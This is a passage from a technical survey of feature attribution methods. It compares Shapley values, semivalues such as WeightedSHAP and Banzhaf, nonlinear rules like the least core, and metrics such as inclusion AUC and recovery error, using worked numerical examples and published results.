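Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. In feature attribution, the features are the participants, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. Kwon and Zou use

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\right]$$

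This is the best guess at the output given only the features in $S$, minus the average output. With no features the value is 0, and with all of them it is $f(x)$ minus the average. Other value functions set the unknown features to fixed reference values, as a deletion test does with its fill. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) notes that the meaning of the attributions depends on the choice of value function, whatever averaging follows.

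The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a subset $S$ is the change in value when $i$ joins it, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Write $\Delta_j(x_i)$ for the average of this change over all subsets of $j-1$ other features. Then $\Delta_1$ is what the feature contributes when nothing else is known, and $\Delta_d$, the last marginal contribution, is what it adds when the other $d-1$ features are all known. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same weight:

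$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \Delta_j(x_i)$$

Averaging a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could be added gives the same number, because a feature is equally likely to take any position in a random order. With 100 features, its single contribution to the empty subset therefore counts as much as its roughly $5 \times 10^{28}$ contributions to subsets of 49 features combined.

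Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The attributions add up to the value of all features together | $\sum_i \phi_i = v(\text{all})$ |
| Symmetry | Two features that contribute equally to every subset get equal attributions | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{k\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $k$, then $\phi_i = \phi_k$ |
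| Null player | A feature that never changes the value gets zero | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i = 0$ |
| Linearity | Adding or rescaling value functions does the same to the attributions | $\phi_i(a u + b v) = a\,\phi_i(u) + b\,\phi_i(v)$ |

Efficiency is the property that the Integrated Gradients paper calls completeness, with the average output as the reference. None of the axioms concerns ranking, and none requires the three features with the largest attributions to recover more of the prediction than any other three.

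### Scoring a ranking by what it recovers

Inclusion AUC measures how much a ranking's top features achieve. The tester starts with no features, adds them from the highest rank down, and records a result $U$ at each step:

$$\text{Inclusion AUC} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} U(S_k)$$

Here $S_k$ contains the top $k$ features. Papers differ in what they record. *FastSHAP* (2021) uses classification accuracy, *Don't be fooled* uses the log-likelihood of the label, and *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's expected output for a single input. *OrdShap* (2025) calls the area insertion AUC if the tester records the output, and inclusion AUC if the tester checks whether the prediction matches the original.

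Kwon and Zou mainly use a related score, the area under the prediction recovery error curve, and here a lower number is better:

$$\text{Recovery error} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \left| f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_{S_k} = x_{S_k}\right] \right|$$

Each term is the distance between the actual prediction and the best guess from the top $k$ features. The features are ranked by the absolute size of their attributions, so a large negative attribution comes before a small positive one.

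### Two features in the wrong order

The example model is $f = 1.5\,x_1 + x_2$, and the input is $x = (1, -2)$. Both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6, so the best guess for one feature is 0.6 times the value of the other.

| Known | Best guess at the output | Distance from −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only $x_1 = 1$ | 1.5 × 1 + 0.6 = 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Only $x_2 = -2$ | 1.5 × (−1.2) − 2 = −3.8 | 3.3 |
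| Both | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 0 |

The average output is 0, so the guesses are also the values $v(S)$, and the marginal contributions are the differences between them:

| Feature | Added first | Added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2.1 | −0.5 − (−3.8) = 3.3 | 2.7 |
| $x_2$ | −3.8 | −0.5 − 2.1 = −2.6 | −3.2 |

The Shapley values add up to −0.5, as efficiency requires. Ranking them by size puts $x_2$ first, which leaves an error of 3.3, whereas starting with $x_1$ would leave only 2.6.

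The last marginal contributions, 3.3 and −2.6, rank $x_1$ first. With two features, ranking by the size of these contributions always gives the best order, because the error left once one feature is known equals the size of the other's last contribution. Starting with the feature whose last contribution is larger in size therefore leaves the smaller error.

The example input is unusual, because positively correlated features rarely take such large values of opposite sign. The formulas for this model show that the Shapley value picks the wrong feature when $x_2$ has the opposite sign to $x_1$ and is between 1.5 and 9 times as large. About 9% of inputs meet this condition. With a correlation of 0.2, the share is only 2.5%. Kwon and Zou mapped the failures for two linear models at both correlations and found some in all four cases, with more at the higher correlation.

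The same ranking becomes correct if we change the value function, setting the unknown feature to its average of 0 instead of inferring it from the known one. The Shapley values are then 1.5 and −2, so $x_2$ still comes first. When the tester also fills in the average, $x_2$ alone gives an output of −2, which is 1.5 away from the prediction, while $x_1$ alone gives 1.5, which is 2 away.

Taking the sign into account also changes the result. Suppose we rank the original Shapley values from most positive to most negative, as Li and colleagues do, and add up the outputs instead of the errors. The ranking then starts with $x_1$ and scores 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6, compared with −3.8 − 0.5 = −4.3 for the other order. Hama and colleagues note that sorting by Shapley value is always optimal for this kind of score when there are only two features.

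The recovery error also favours small groups of features whose contributions sum to a value near the prediction, and these are not necessarily the most influential features. This is true however we average the marginal contributions. Suppose three independent features contribute 3, 3 and −4 to an additive model, for a total of 2. Each feature contributes the same amount whenever it is added, so the Shapley value and every $\Delta_j$ agree on these numbers. Ranking the features by absolute size puts −4 first and leaves errors of 6, 3 and 0 as they are added, while the order 3, −4, 3 leaves errors of 1, 3 and 0.

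### A hundred features

Kwon and Zou also ran a simulation with 100 mutually correlated features. Only the first 20 directly affected the outcome, with coefficients falling from 1 to 0.81. They fitted a linear model to 10,000 examples, computed the marginal contributions from exact formulas, and compared rankings on 100 new inputs. Ranking by $\Delta_1$ recovered the prediction slowest, ranking by the Shapley value was faster, and ranking by the last marginal contribution was fastest. The gap between the two fastest was wider with a correlation of 0.6 than with 0.2.

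Their formulas show why $\Delta_1$ does so badly. At a correlation of 0.6, you can predict a lot about the 20 features that matter from any one feature. If the fitted coefficients equal the true ones, $\Delta_1$ is 11.3 times the feature's value for the most heavily weighted feature and 10.9 times for one the model ignores. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on which features have unusual values.

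The last marginal contribution separates the two groups cleanly. For a linear model it equals

$$\Delta_d(x_i) = \beta_i \left( x_i - \mathbb{E}\left[X_i \mid \text{all other features}\right] \right)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient. An ignored feature has a coefficient of zero and gets zero, so the 20 features that matter come first and the error then vanishes. The Shapley value falls in between because it averages over all sizes. Leaving aside the terms that depend on the other features' values, it multiplies an ignored feature's value by about 0.6 and the most heavily weighted one's by about 1.6. An ignored feature with an extreme value can thus easily outrank a useful one with an ordinary value.

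These results are for a correlation of 0.6. The recovery errors appear to be averages over the 100 steps rather than sums, since the error after the first step alone should be larger than any of the reported values.

| Ranking | Recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Last marginal contribution | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The last marginal contribution beats the Shapley value by 0.16, a modest margin given standard errors of 0.06 and 0.08. Kwon and Zou's own method, WeightedSHAP, has less than half the Shapley value's recovery error.

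### Why not just use the last marginal contribution?

For most models there is no exact formula for $v(S)$, so Kwon and Zou train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the model's output from any subset of the features. In their simulation, the estimates were least accurate for the last marginal contribution. This contribution is the difference between two values that are usually close together, so even small errors in the surrogate can exceed it. It also comes from a single subset, so the errors can't average out. The Shapley value is easier to estimate because it averages over many subsets, but this also dilutes the most useful contributions.

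The last marginal contribution has another weakness, which does not appear in a simulation without near-copies. An example is the earlier flat that is 50 euros cheaper than average (−120 for its area, +40 for its balcony and +30 for its distance), in the case where the number of rooms determines the area exactly and the other features are independent of both. Area and the number of rooms then each add nothing once the other is known.

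| Ranking | Area | Rooms | Balcony | Distance | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −60 | −60 | 40 | 30 | 70 + 70 + 30 + 0 = 170 |
| Last marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 90 + 120 + 0 + 0 = 210 |

The Shapley value does better here, because the last marginal contribution ranks the main reason for the low rent last. Neither finds the best order, which is area, balcony, distance, rooms, with a total error of 100. Any fixed weighting of subset sizes is likely to work well for some kinds of data and badly for others.

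### Semivalues and WeightedSHAP

If we drop efficiency and keep the other axioms, many attribution rules become possible. They are called semivalues, and each one is a weighted average of the marginal contributions:

$$\phi_i^{w} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\, \Delta_j(x_i), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j = 1$$

Symmetry is the reason that the weights depend only on the size of a subset and not on which features it contains, as *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) explains. To rule out negative weights, Li and colleagues also list monotonicity, which says that a feature that never lowers the value can't get a negative attribution. Some well-known members of the family are:

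- the Shapley value, with equal weight on every size
- the last marginal contribution, with all the weight on $\Delta_d$
- the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset the same weight, so that medium sizes dominate because there are far more subsets of those sizes
- the Beta Shapley values, whose two parameters shift the weight towards small or large subsets

In the two-feature example, a semivalue ranks $x_1$ first if it gives the last marginal contribution more than about 71% of the weight. The Shapley value gives it 50%.

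Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is irrelevant to a ranking, because doubling every attribution would break the axiom without changing the order. This shows that a good ranking doesn't need efficiency, but not that efficiency does harm. The harm comes from combining it with the other axioms, since together they allow only equal weights. Even then, the effect can depend on whether features are ranked by signed value or by absolute size. With two features, moving weight to the last marginal contribution shifts both attributions by the same amount. In the example, both rise by 0.6, from 2.7 to 3.3 and from −3.2 to −2.6. The order from most positive to most negative is therefore the same for every semivalue, and only the order by absolute size can change.

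WeightedSHAP chooses the weights separately for each input:

1. Estimate the marginal contributions of every feature at every subset size.
2. Combine them with each of about a dozen sets of weights, including equal weights, all the weight on $\Delta_1$ and all the weight on $\Delta_d$.
3. Rank the features under each set of weights and compute the recovery error.
4. Keep the attribution with the lowest error.

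Choosing the weights adds little computing time. On a table of credit card transactions, estimating the marginal contributions took 20.7 seconds per input and choosing the weights took 0.18 seconds.

### The results on real tables

Kwon and Zou tested the method on one artificial table and 11 real ones, including house prices, wine quality and credit card fraud. They made the real tables harder by adding artificial columns that correlate with the original features but have no direct link to the outcome, until two thirds of the columns were artificial. Small subsets then give credit to features that the model hardly needs, so these tests should favour methods that can shift weight to large subsets. Kwon and Zou report that their preprocessing does not change the main result.

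WeightedSHAP had a lower recovery error than the Shapley value on every table. Its top features usually predicted the actual outcome better than the Shapley value's, or about as well. On the fraud table, its top 14 features gave an AUC of 0.995 (the probability that the model ranks a random fraudulent transaction above a random honest one). The Shapley ranking never reached that figure.

However, part of this success is built into the method. For each input, WeightedSHAP tries the Shapley weights along with the others and keeps whichever has the lowest recovery error on that input, so it can't have a higher recovery error than the Shapley value. Kwon and Zou acknowledge this and present it as an advantage, because a user can replace recovery error with any other score. Still, a lower recovery error doesn't show that the method has found something general about which subset sizes matter. A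 stricter test would choose the weights on some inputs and score them on others.

The comparison with actual outcomes is more independent, but an odd result on the airfoil table is a reason for caution. Kwon and Zou report that WeightedSHAP reached a squared error of 0.53 with 10 features and that the Shapley value never reached it. Both methods have the same error once all 15 features are included, so that error must be above 0.53, which means that 10 features predicted the outcome better than all 15. This may be because WeightedSHAP uses the original model's prediction to choose its weights. It picks features that bring the surrogate's prediction close to the original model's, and the original model may be more accurate than the surrogate.

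Li and colleagues offer better evidence against equal weights, although they set out to study a different axiom. They trained small tree-based models on 12 tables and computed the inclusion AUC of the Banzhaf value and of ten Beta Shapley values, including the Shapley value itself. They calculated all the values exactly, so estimation error did not affect the results. The Banzhaf value has no weights to tune, yet it beat the best of the ten on 8 of the 12 tables, mostly by small margins, such as 10.32 against 10.28 on one table and 24.53 against 24.21 on another.

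No other fixed weighting seems to be best in general. On the four remaining tables, the best Beta Shapley value beat the Banzhaf value. In experiments with decision trees, *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) found that the Beta Shapley value with the best insertion score often did not have the best deletion score. Kwon and Zou likewise say that no single method does best at both adding and removing features, and conclude that the user should decide what to optimise.

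### When the sizes of the numbers matter

Ranking features is only one use of an attribution. If a landlord tells a tenant that the balcony adds 40 euros to the rent, the size of the number matters, and the tenant may reasonably expect the parts to add up to the whole. The Shapley values in the rent example do, since −60 − 60 + 40 + 30 = −50 and the flat is 50 euros cheaper than average. The last marginal contributions add up to +70, so anyone who read them as a breakdown of the price would think the flat was expensive.

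The same problem arises in the two-feature example, where the last marginal contributions rank the features correctly but add up to +0.7 when the prediction is −0.5. Rescaling them to the right total would reverse both signs. Dropping efficiency is therefore reasonable if the aim is a short list of features that reproduces the prediction, but not if people will read the numbers as shares of the prediction. Inclusion AUC and recovery error don't measure this loss because they use only the order of the features.

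### Kernel SHAP on regression models

The Shapley value does well on some other ranking tests. Hama and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on two regression networks, one predicting house prices in Bangalore from 38 features and the other predicting the mass produced in electron collisions from 16. They compared five other methods with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the network's outputs for many subsets of the features.

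In regression, both ends of the curve can be far from zero. Hama and colleagues therefore measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends, so that a larger area is better in both tests. In the main experiments, each input's reference was another real record with similar features but a very different prediction. The numbers below are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Houses, insertion | Houses, deletion | Collisions, insertion | Collisions, deletion |
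|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| Gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| Random | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Kernel SHAP came first in three columns and missed first place by 0.002 in the other. It also came first in both tests on the collision data when the reference was a random record or the average of all records. Integrated Gradients was usually close behind and much faster.

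This does not contradict Kwon and Zou. Hama and colleagues tested no other semivalue, so their results show that the Shapley value beats gradients and LIME, not that equal weights are the best choice. Their tests also favour Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME by filling in missing features with the reference values these methods use. Kwon and Zou instead infer the missing features from the known ones, which is why correlation causes so much trouble in their examples.

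Hama and colleagues also prove that sorting by Shapley value gives the largest area for additive models and for increasing functions of them, such as logistic regression. With other models it can fail to do so, as their three-feature example shows. Suppose the features add 3, 2 and 1 to an output that starts at 0, but the first two overlap, so that having both lowers the output by 1.5. The Shapley value splits this reduction equally between them, which gives 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Adding the features in that order produces outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Adding the third feature before the second gives a larger area, with outputs of 3, 4 and 4.5, because the second adds only 0.5 once the first is in. They don't regard this as a fault in either measure, since the Shapley value averages a feature's contributions over many subsets and the area counts its contribution to just one.

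Kernel SHAP's advantage largely disappeared when Hama and colleagues retrained the networks, as in ROAR. The prediction error rose in almost a straight line as they removed more features, so removing the top-ranked ones did about as much damage as removing the rest. On the house-price data, ranking features by the absolute size of their Integrated Gradients attributions even worked better than Kernel SHAP. Hama and colleagues suggest that both methods may have failed to find the important features, or that the remaining features could stand in for the removed ones. The second explanation is plausible at least for the collision data, where 8 of the 16 features are calculated from the other 8.

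## The Shapley value and the linearity axiom: different models, same scores

Dropping the efficiency axiom leaves the semivalues, which all still obey linearity, meaning that the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of their scores. Li and colleagues argue that linearity is also a problem, because a linear rule gives identical scores to many value functions that have different best rankings, so its ranking must be wrong for some of them.

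### A change that leaves the scores alone

A model with $n$ features has $2^n$ subsets of features, so its value function consists of $2^n$ numbers. The Shapley value reduces these to $n$ numbers, one score per feature. Because this mapping is linear, the value functions that give every feature a score of zero form a space of dimension $2^n - n$, called the null space. Adding any function in the null space to a value function leaves every score unchanged. With ten features, 1,024 numbers are reduced to 10, so there are 1,014 independent ways to change the value function without changing any score.

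One kind of change in the null space raises the values of a subset and its complement (all the other features) by the same amount. Every feature belongs to exactly one of the two. Raising the value of the set that contains a feature increases that feature's score, and raising the value of the other set lowers it by the same amount, so the score stays the same.

Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 contribute 3, 2 and 1 to an additive value function, and we then raise the values of the feature sets {2} and {1, 3} by 3 each.

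| Subset | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Altered | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 6 |

The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1 in both rows. Feature 2, for example, now contributes 5 instead of 2 when it comes first and −1 instead of 2 when it comes last, but these changes cancel because both cases have a weight of one third.

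Inclusion AUC sums the values obtained by adding features one at a time, from the highest rank down. The Shapley order 1, 2, 3 scores 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 in both rows. No order scores higher in the additive row, but in the altered row the order 1, 3, 2 scores 3 + 7 + 6 = 16, and the order 2, 1, 3 also scores 16.

This failure depends on the metric. If we also remove features in rank order and subtract the sum of those outputs from the inclusion sum, the Shapley order (1, 2, 3) scores 14 − 10 = 4, the highest of all six orders. The two orders with the highest inclusion sums score 16 − 14 = 2. Raising the outputs for a subset and its complement by the same amount adds equally to both sums, so their difference doesn't change.

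### Almost any order can become the best

Theorem 4.1 in Li and colleagues' paper generalises the example to three or more features. All possible orders of the features fall into at least two groups. For any value function and any of these groups, one can change the value function without changing its Shapley values so that every order with the best inclusion AUC is in that group.

Their proof implies a stronger result than the theorem. Each group consists of an order and its reverse when there are three features, but just one order when there are four or more. With four or more features, any order can therefore become the only best one while the Shapley values stay the same.

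However, the change may have to be large. In the three-feature example, raising the values of the two subsets by less than 1 would have left 1, 2, 3 in first place. The theorem covers every conceivable value function, but it doesn't establish how often trained models differ in these ways.

The problem with a linear rule is that if adding a change to one value function leaves its scores the same, adding that change to any other value function does too, however large the change is and whatever it does to the best order. Compression alone doesn't cause the failure, since $n$ numbers are enough to record any ranking. A method that tried every order and scored each feature by its place in the best one would also return $n$ numbers, and it would never fail on this metric.

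### Two best rankings that add up to the worst

Li and colleagues also found two value functions with four features for which adding the scores gives badly wrong results. The Shapley values below are for features 1 to 4.

| Value function | Shapley values | Shapley order | Inclusion AUC | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −5.00, −3.67, −0.33, 2.00 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 5.25, 0.42, −2.42, −3.25 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 9 |
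| Sum of the two | 0.25, −3.25, −2.75, −1.25 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | −30 | 0 |

The Shapley order is the best of the 24 possible orders for each part but the worst for the sum. A random search found this pair almost immediately, so such cases are not rare among arbitrary value functions. But these functions are very erratic. In the first, adding feature 2 to features 1 and 4 raises the value from −10 to 8. Few real models are likely to behave like this, so the example shows that such a reversal is possible but not that it is common.

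### The right order for a slightly wrong model

For an additive value function, sorting the features by their contributions always gives the best inclusion AUC. Li and colleagues use this to interpret a Shapley ranking as the best order for the additive function that most closely fits the real value function by weighted least squares.

For the altered three-feature example, the best fit is a constant of 1 plus contributions of 3, 2 and 1. The fit excludes the empty and full sets. It is 2 too low for {2} and {1, 3} and 1 too high for the other four subsets. The Shapley order is optimal for this approximation but not for the function itself. Every other semivalue has the same interpretation, with different weights in the fit.

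Li and colleagues then change how the fit penalises errors. Their $p$-norm methods choose contributions $x_i$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_{S} \Big| \, b + \sum_{i \in S} x_i - v(S) \, \Big|^p$$

With $p = 2$ this gives the Banzhaf value, which is linear. A larger $p$ gives large errors more weight, and in the limit $p = \infty$ only the largest error counts. For every $p$ above 1, the methods satisfy the symmetry, null player and monotonicity axioms. With more than two features, they are linear only at $p = 2$.

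The least core is an older nonlinear rule from game theory. It keeps efficiency and, subject to that, minimises the largest shortfall, as *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) describes it. A subset has a shortfall if its features' scores add up to less than its value:

$$\min_{x,\, \varepsilon \ge 0} \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i} x_i = v(\text{all}), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S$$

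Often many sets of scores achieve the minimum. The egalitarian least core picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

None of these rules fixes the three-feature example. Every $p$-norm method with $p$ above 1 returns 3, 2 and 1 again, and the egalitarian least core gives all three features a score of 2. Giving up linearity avoids the theorem, but these methods still approximate the model with an additive function, and no additive function can represent that features 1 and 3 are worth more together than separately.

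### Do nonlinear rules rank better in practice?

Li and colleagues compared the Banzhaf value, ten Beta Shapley values and six nonlinear rules on 12 tabular datasets, averaging over 100 inputs per dataset. A nonlinear rule had the highest inclusion AUC on 10 of the 12 datasets. The table gives six of the results.

| Data | Best of 11 linear rules | 5-norm | Egalitarian least core |
|---|---|---|---|
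| Letter recognition | 1.85 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| Jannis (a benchmark table) | 24.53 | 27.27 | 25.19 |
| Theorem proving | 31.52 | 33.50 | 30.08 |
| Superconductors | 31.64 | 31.67 | 31.95 |
| Spam | 26.83 | 26.74 | 26.14 |
| Credit | 3.37 | 3.29 | 3.13 |

The 5-norm rule alone beat the best of all 11 linear rules on 8 tables. This is stronger evidence than the count of 10, because it doesn't depend on picking the best of six candidates. On the tables with more than 30 features, Li and colleagues computed the linear rules exactly but could only fit the nonlinear ones to a sample of subsets, so the comparison there probably understates how well the nonlinear rules perform. However, the gains range from very large to negligible, and the least core beat the linear rules on only 5 tables.

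In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li and colleagues drop the additive approximation and look directly for a set of features that gives a high output by itself and whose removal leaves a low one. Every feature starts with a 50% chance of being in the set. At each of 100 steps, the method computes the gradient, which is how the expected output would change with each chance, and moves the chances in the direction that helps. A feature's score is its average gradient over the steps. After a single step, the scores are the Banzhaf values.

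On decision trees for nine tables, this ranking clearly beat the semivalues on insertion and scored about the same on deletion. In the three-feature example it also returns 3, 2, 1, which is correct for its own goal because 1, 2, 3 is the best order only when deletion also counts.

### The fire in the stove

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) applies the least core to photographs, where it gives some background clues lower scores than the Shapley value does. In a photograph of a stove with a fire in it, the fire raises the network's score for "stove" when little else is visible. But in one sample where most of the evidence for the stove was already visible, adding the fire lowered the score from 9.00 to 7.80. The Shapley value gives the fire 3.60, and the least core gives it 0.85. In a photograph of a flagpole, the Shapley value gives the flag 3.76 and the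 least core gives it 1.77, although adding the flag to a similar sample lowered the score from 9.87 to 7.05.

In the least core, the scores must add up to the value of the whole image, and the rest of the image must get at least its own value minus $\varepsilon$. The fire can therefore get at most what it adds to the otherwise complete image, plus $\varepsilon$. The amount it adds is its last marginal contribution, the score that ranked features best in Kwon and Zou's simulation with 100 correlated features.

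It is less clear that the Shapley value is wrong here. The fire helps when the network sees little else, and averaging over all contexts is meant to reflect that. Nagarajan and colleagues also kept only regions whose effect switches from positive to negative as more of the image appears, so their examples come from the cases where the two rules should differ most.

Computation is the main obstacle. An image with 64 patches has $2^{64}$ subsets of patches, each with its own constraint. In one experiment, the team sampled 6,400 of these subsets. They cite a finding that such sampling can make harmful features harder to identify.

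Results from a related task are also mixed. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) scores training examples instead of features, removes the highest-scoring ones in steps of 5% and retrains the model. On data about Boston house prices and diabetes, removing the examples ranked highest by the least core hurt the model more than removing those ranked highest by the Shapley value. The reverse was true on Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes on chatbot answers.

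### Scores and small changes to the input

A loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Both questions concern how the output changes when a feature changes slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that users cannot reliably answer such questions with a large class of attribution methods unless they know more about the model.

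The class contains every method with two properties. The first is completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus its average over some reference inputs. They call the second linearity, but it is weaker than the Shapley axiom of the same name. It requires only that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP (the usual name for Shapley values applied to features) and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

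Suppose a model predicts rent from area alone. It predicts 760 euros for 50 square metres, and between 45 and 55 square metres its prediction rises by 12 euros per square metre. The reference flat has 60 square metres. By completeness, the score for area must be 760 euros minus the prediction for the reference flat.

| Predicted rent for 60 m² | Score for area |
|---|---|
| 880 | −120 |
| 760 | 0 |
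| 700 | +60 |

One more square metre adds 12 euros in all three models, yet the score is negative, zero or positive depending on the model's output at 60 square metres. A model in which rent falls with area around 50 square metres could get any of the same three scores. So a score of zero doesn't mean that the model doesn't use the area, and a positive score doesn't mean that a larger area raises the rent.

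The general result needs two assumptions. Some of the reference data must lie outside the range of small changes that the user asks about, and the class of models must be flexible enough to vary freely outside that range, as ordinary neural networks are. Then for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both. Suppose a user has to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", from the score alone. Whatever method they use, the guaranteed success rates for the two cases add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

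This is a worst-case result, and trained networks are not designed to be worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues respond first with a proof about simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$. At a particular input and for certain reference data, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the scores showed if raising the feature helps more than lowering it, and if the output reacts strongly at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

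The theorem is about small changes, while SHAP explains the difference from the reference. For the first model in the table, −120 correctly explains why this flat is cheaper than the larger reference flat, but it would be wrong to read it as the effect of adding a square metre.

Li and colleagues cite this theorem as another result that exploits the linearity axiom, but it is not a reason to prefer their alternatives. The models in the proof are sums of one-feature functions. If we fill in missing features from the reference data, all semivalues, the $p$-norm methods and the least core give the same scores for such models, so the counterexamples apply to all of them.

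Bilodeau and colleagues suggest skipping the scores and querying the model directly with many slightly changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a reaction to ten pixels of a watermark more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate.

### A test inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP predicts the effects of changes inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. The test had three steps:

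1. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from the 32,768 features whether a sentence from a film review is positive.
2. Compute each feature's SHAP score for the probe's output, averaged over 2,000 sentences.
3. Raise 116 of the features, one at a time, inside GPT-2 and measure how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifts.

The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured shifts. The first column ignores signs, and the second includes them.

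| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP weakly tracks the size of an effect but not its direction, since −0.054 is indistinguishable from zero. The probe's plain weights track the direction of an effect but not its size.

Much of this probably comes from the averaging. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its mean activity in the 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of the difference are mostly due to chance. Likewise, in the rent formula, coefficient × (value − average) is close to zero for every feature when averaged over many flats, while the coefficients keep their signs.

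SHAP scores for single sentences matched the direction of the effect better than averaged scores did. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features active in a sentence, the correlation was 0.144 for that sentence's own scores and −0.311 for the averaged ones. Even 0.144 is low, but the SHAP scores were computed for the probe, while the experiment changed GPT-2, which may use the features differently. The results are therefore a reason not to read an average SHAP score as the effect of raising a feature, but they are weaker evidence about how well SHAP explains the probe.

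### Reasons to keep linearity

Without linearity, Shapley values would be out of reach for many models. A decision tree's value function is a sum with one term per leaf, and each term involves only the features that the tree checks on the way to that leaf. Linearity allows a program to compute the Shapley values leaf by leaf and add them up:

$$\phi_i(\text{tree}) = \sum_{\text{leaves } \ell} \phi_i(\text{leaf } \ell)$$

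The time this takes grows with the number of leaves times the depth of the tree, not with the number of subsets. Li and colleagues used spam data with 57 features, which have more than $10^{17}$ subsets. They computed the linear scores exactly but had to estimate the nonlinear ones from 57,000 subsets. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023), which assigns values to training examples, also singles out linearity among the axioms because a later derivation in the paper uses it.

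Linearity also keeps the explanations of related models consistent. If a bank averages the predictions of five models, each feature's Shapley value for the average is the average of its Shapley values for the five models. If the bank updates a model, the change in each feature's Shapley value is that feature's share of the change in the prediction.

Nonlinear rules can break this even with two features. Let a value function be −1 for feature 1 alone, −2 for feature 2 alone and 0 for both together, and let a second one have the opposite signs. Their sum is zero for every subset. The Shapley values are 0.5 and −0.5 for the first and −0.5 and 0.5 for the second, so they cancel. The egalitarian least core gives 0 and 0 for the first but −0.5 and 0.5 for the second. Adding these scores would give the features −0.5 and 0.5 in a combined model whose output never changes.

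## Measuring and explaining the disagreement between metrics

Metrics for scoring attributions often contradict each other, and not only for images. Barr (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, reports that current metrics also disagree about explanations of tabular classifiers. Metrics could disagree because their measurements are noisy or because they measure different things, so several teams have tested the metrics themselves.

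### Test images as examiners

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrows its approach from psychological testing, where a test is called reliable if it gives consistent results. A test must be reliable to measure the right thing well, though reliability alone doesn't guarantee that it does. The paper treats a metric's scores on each image as one examiner's marks for the attribution methods. If the metric is reliable, it should rank the methods similarly on most images.

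They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and compared four methods: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that returns only positive values. They used an edge filter as a control, as in ROAR. They scored all five on 10,000 test images with two metrics that remove up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with the most relevant (MoRF) or the least relevant (LeRF). A third metric changes one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's attribution with the resulting drop in the output.

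Krippendorff's α measures how well the images agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

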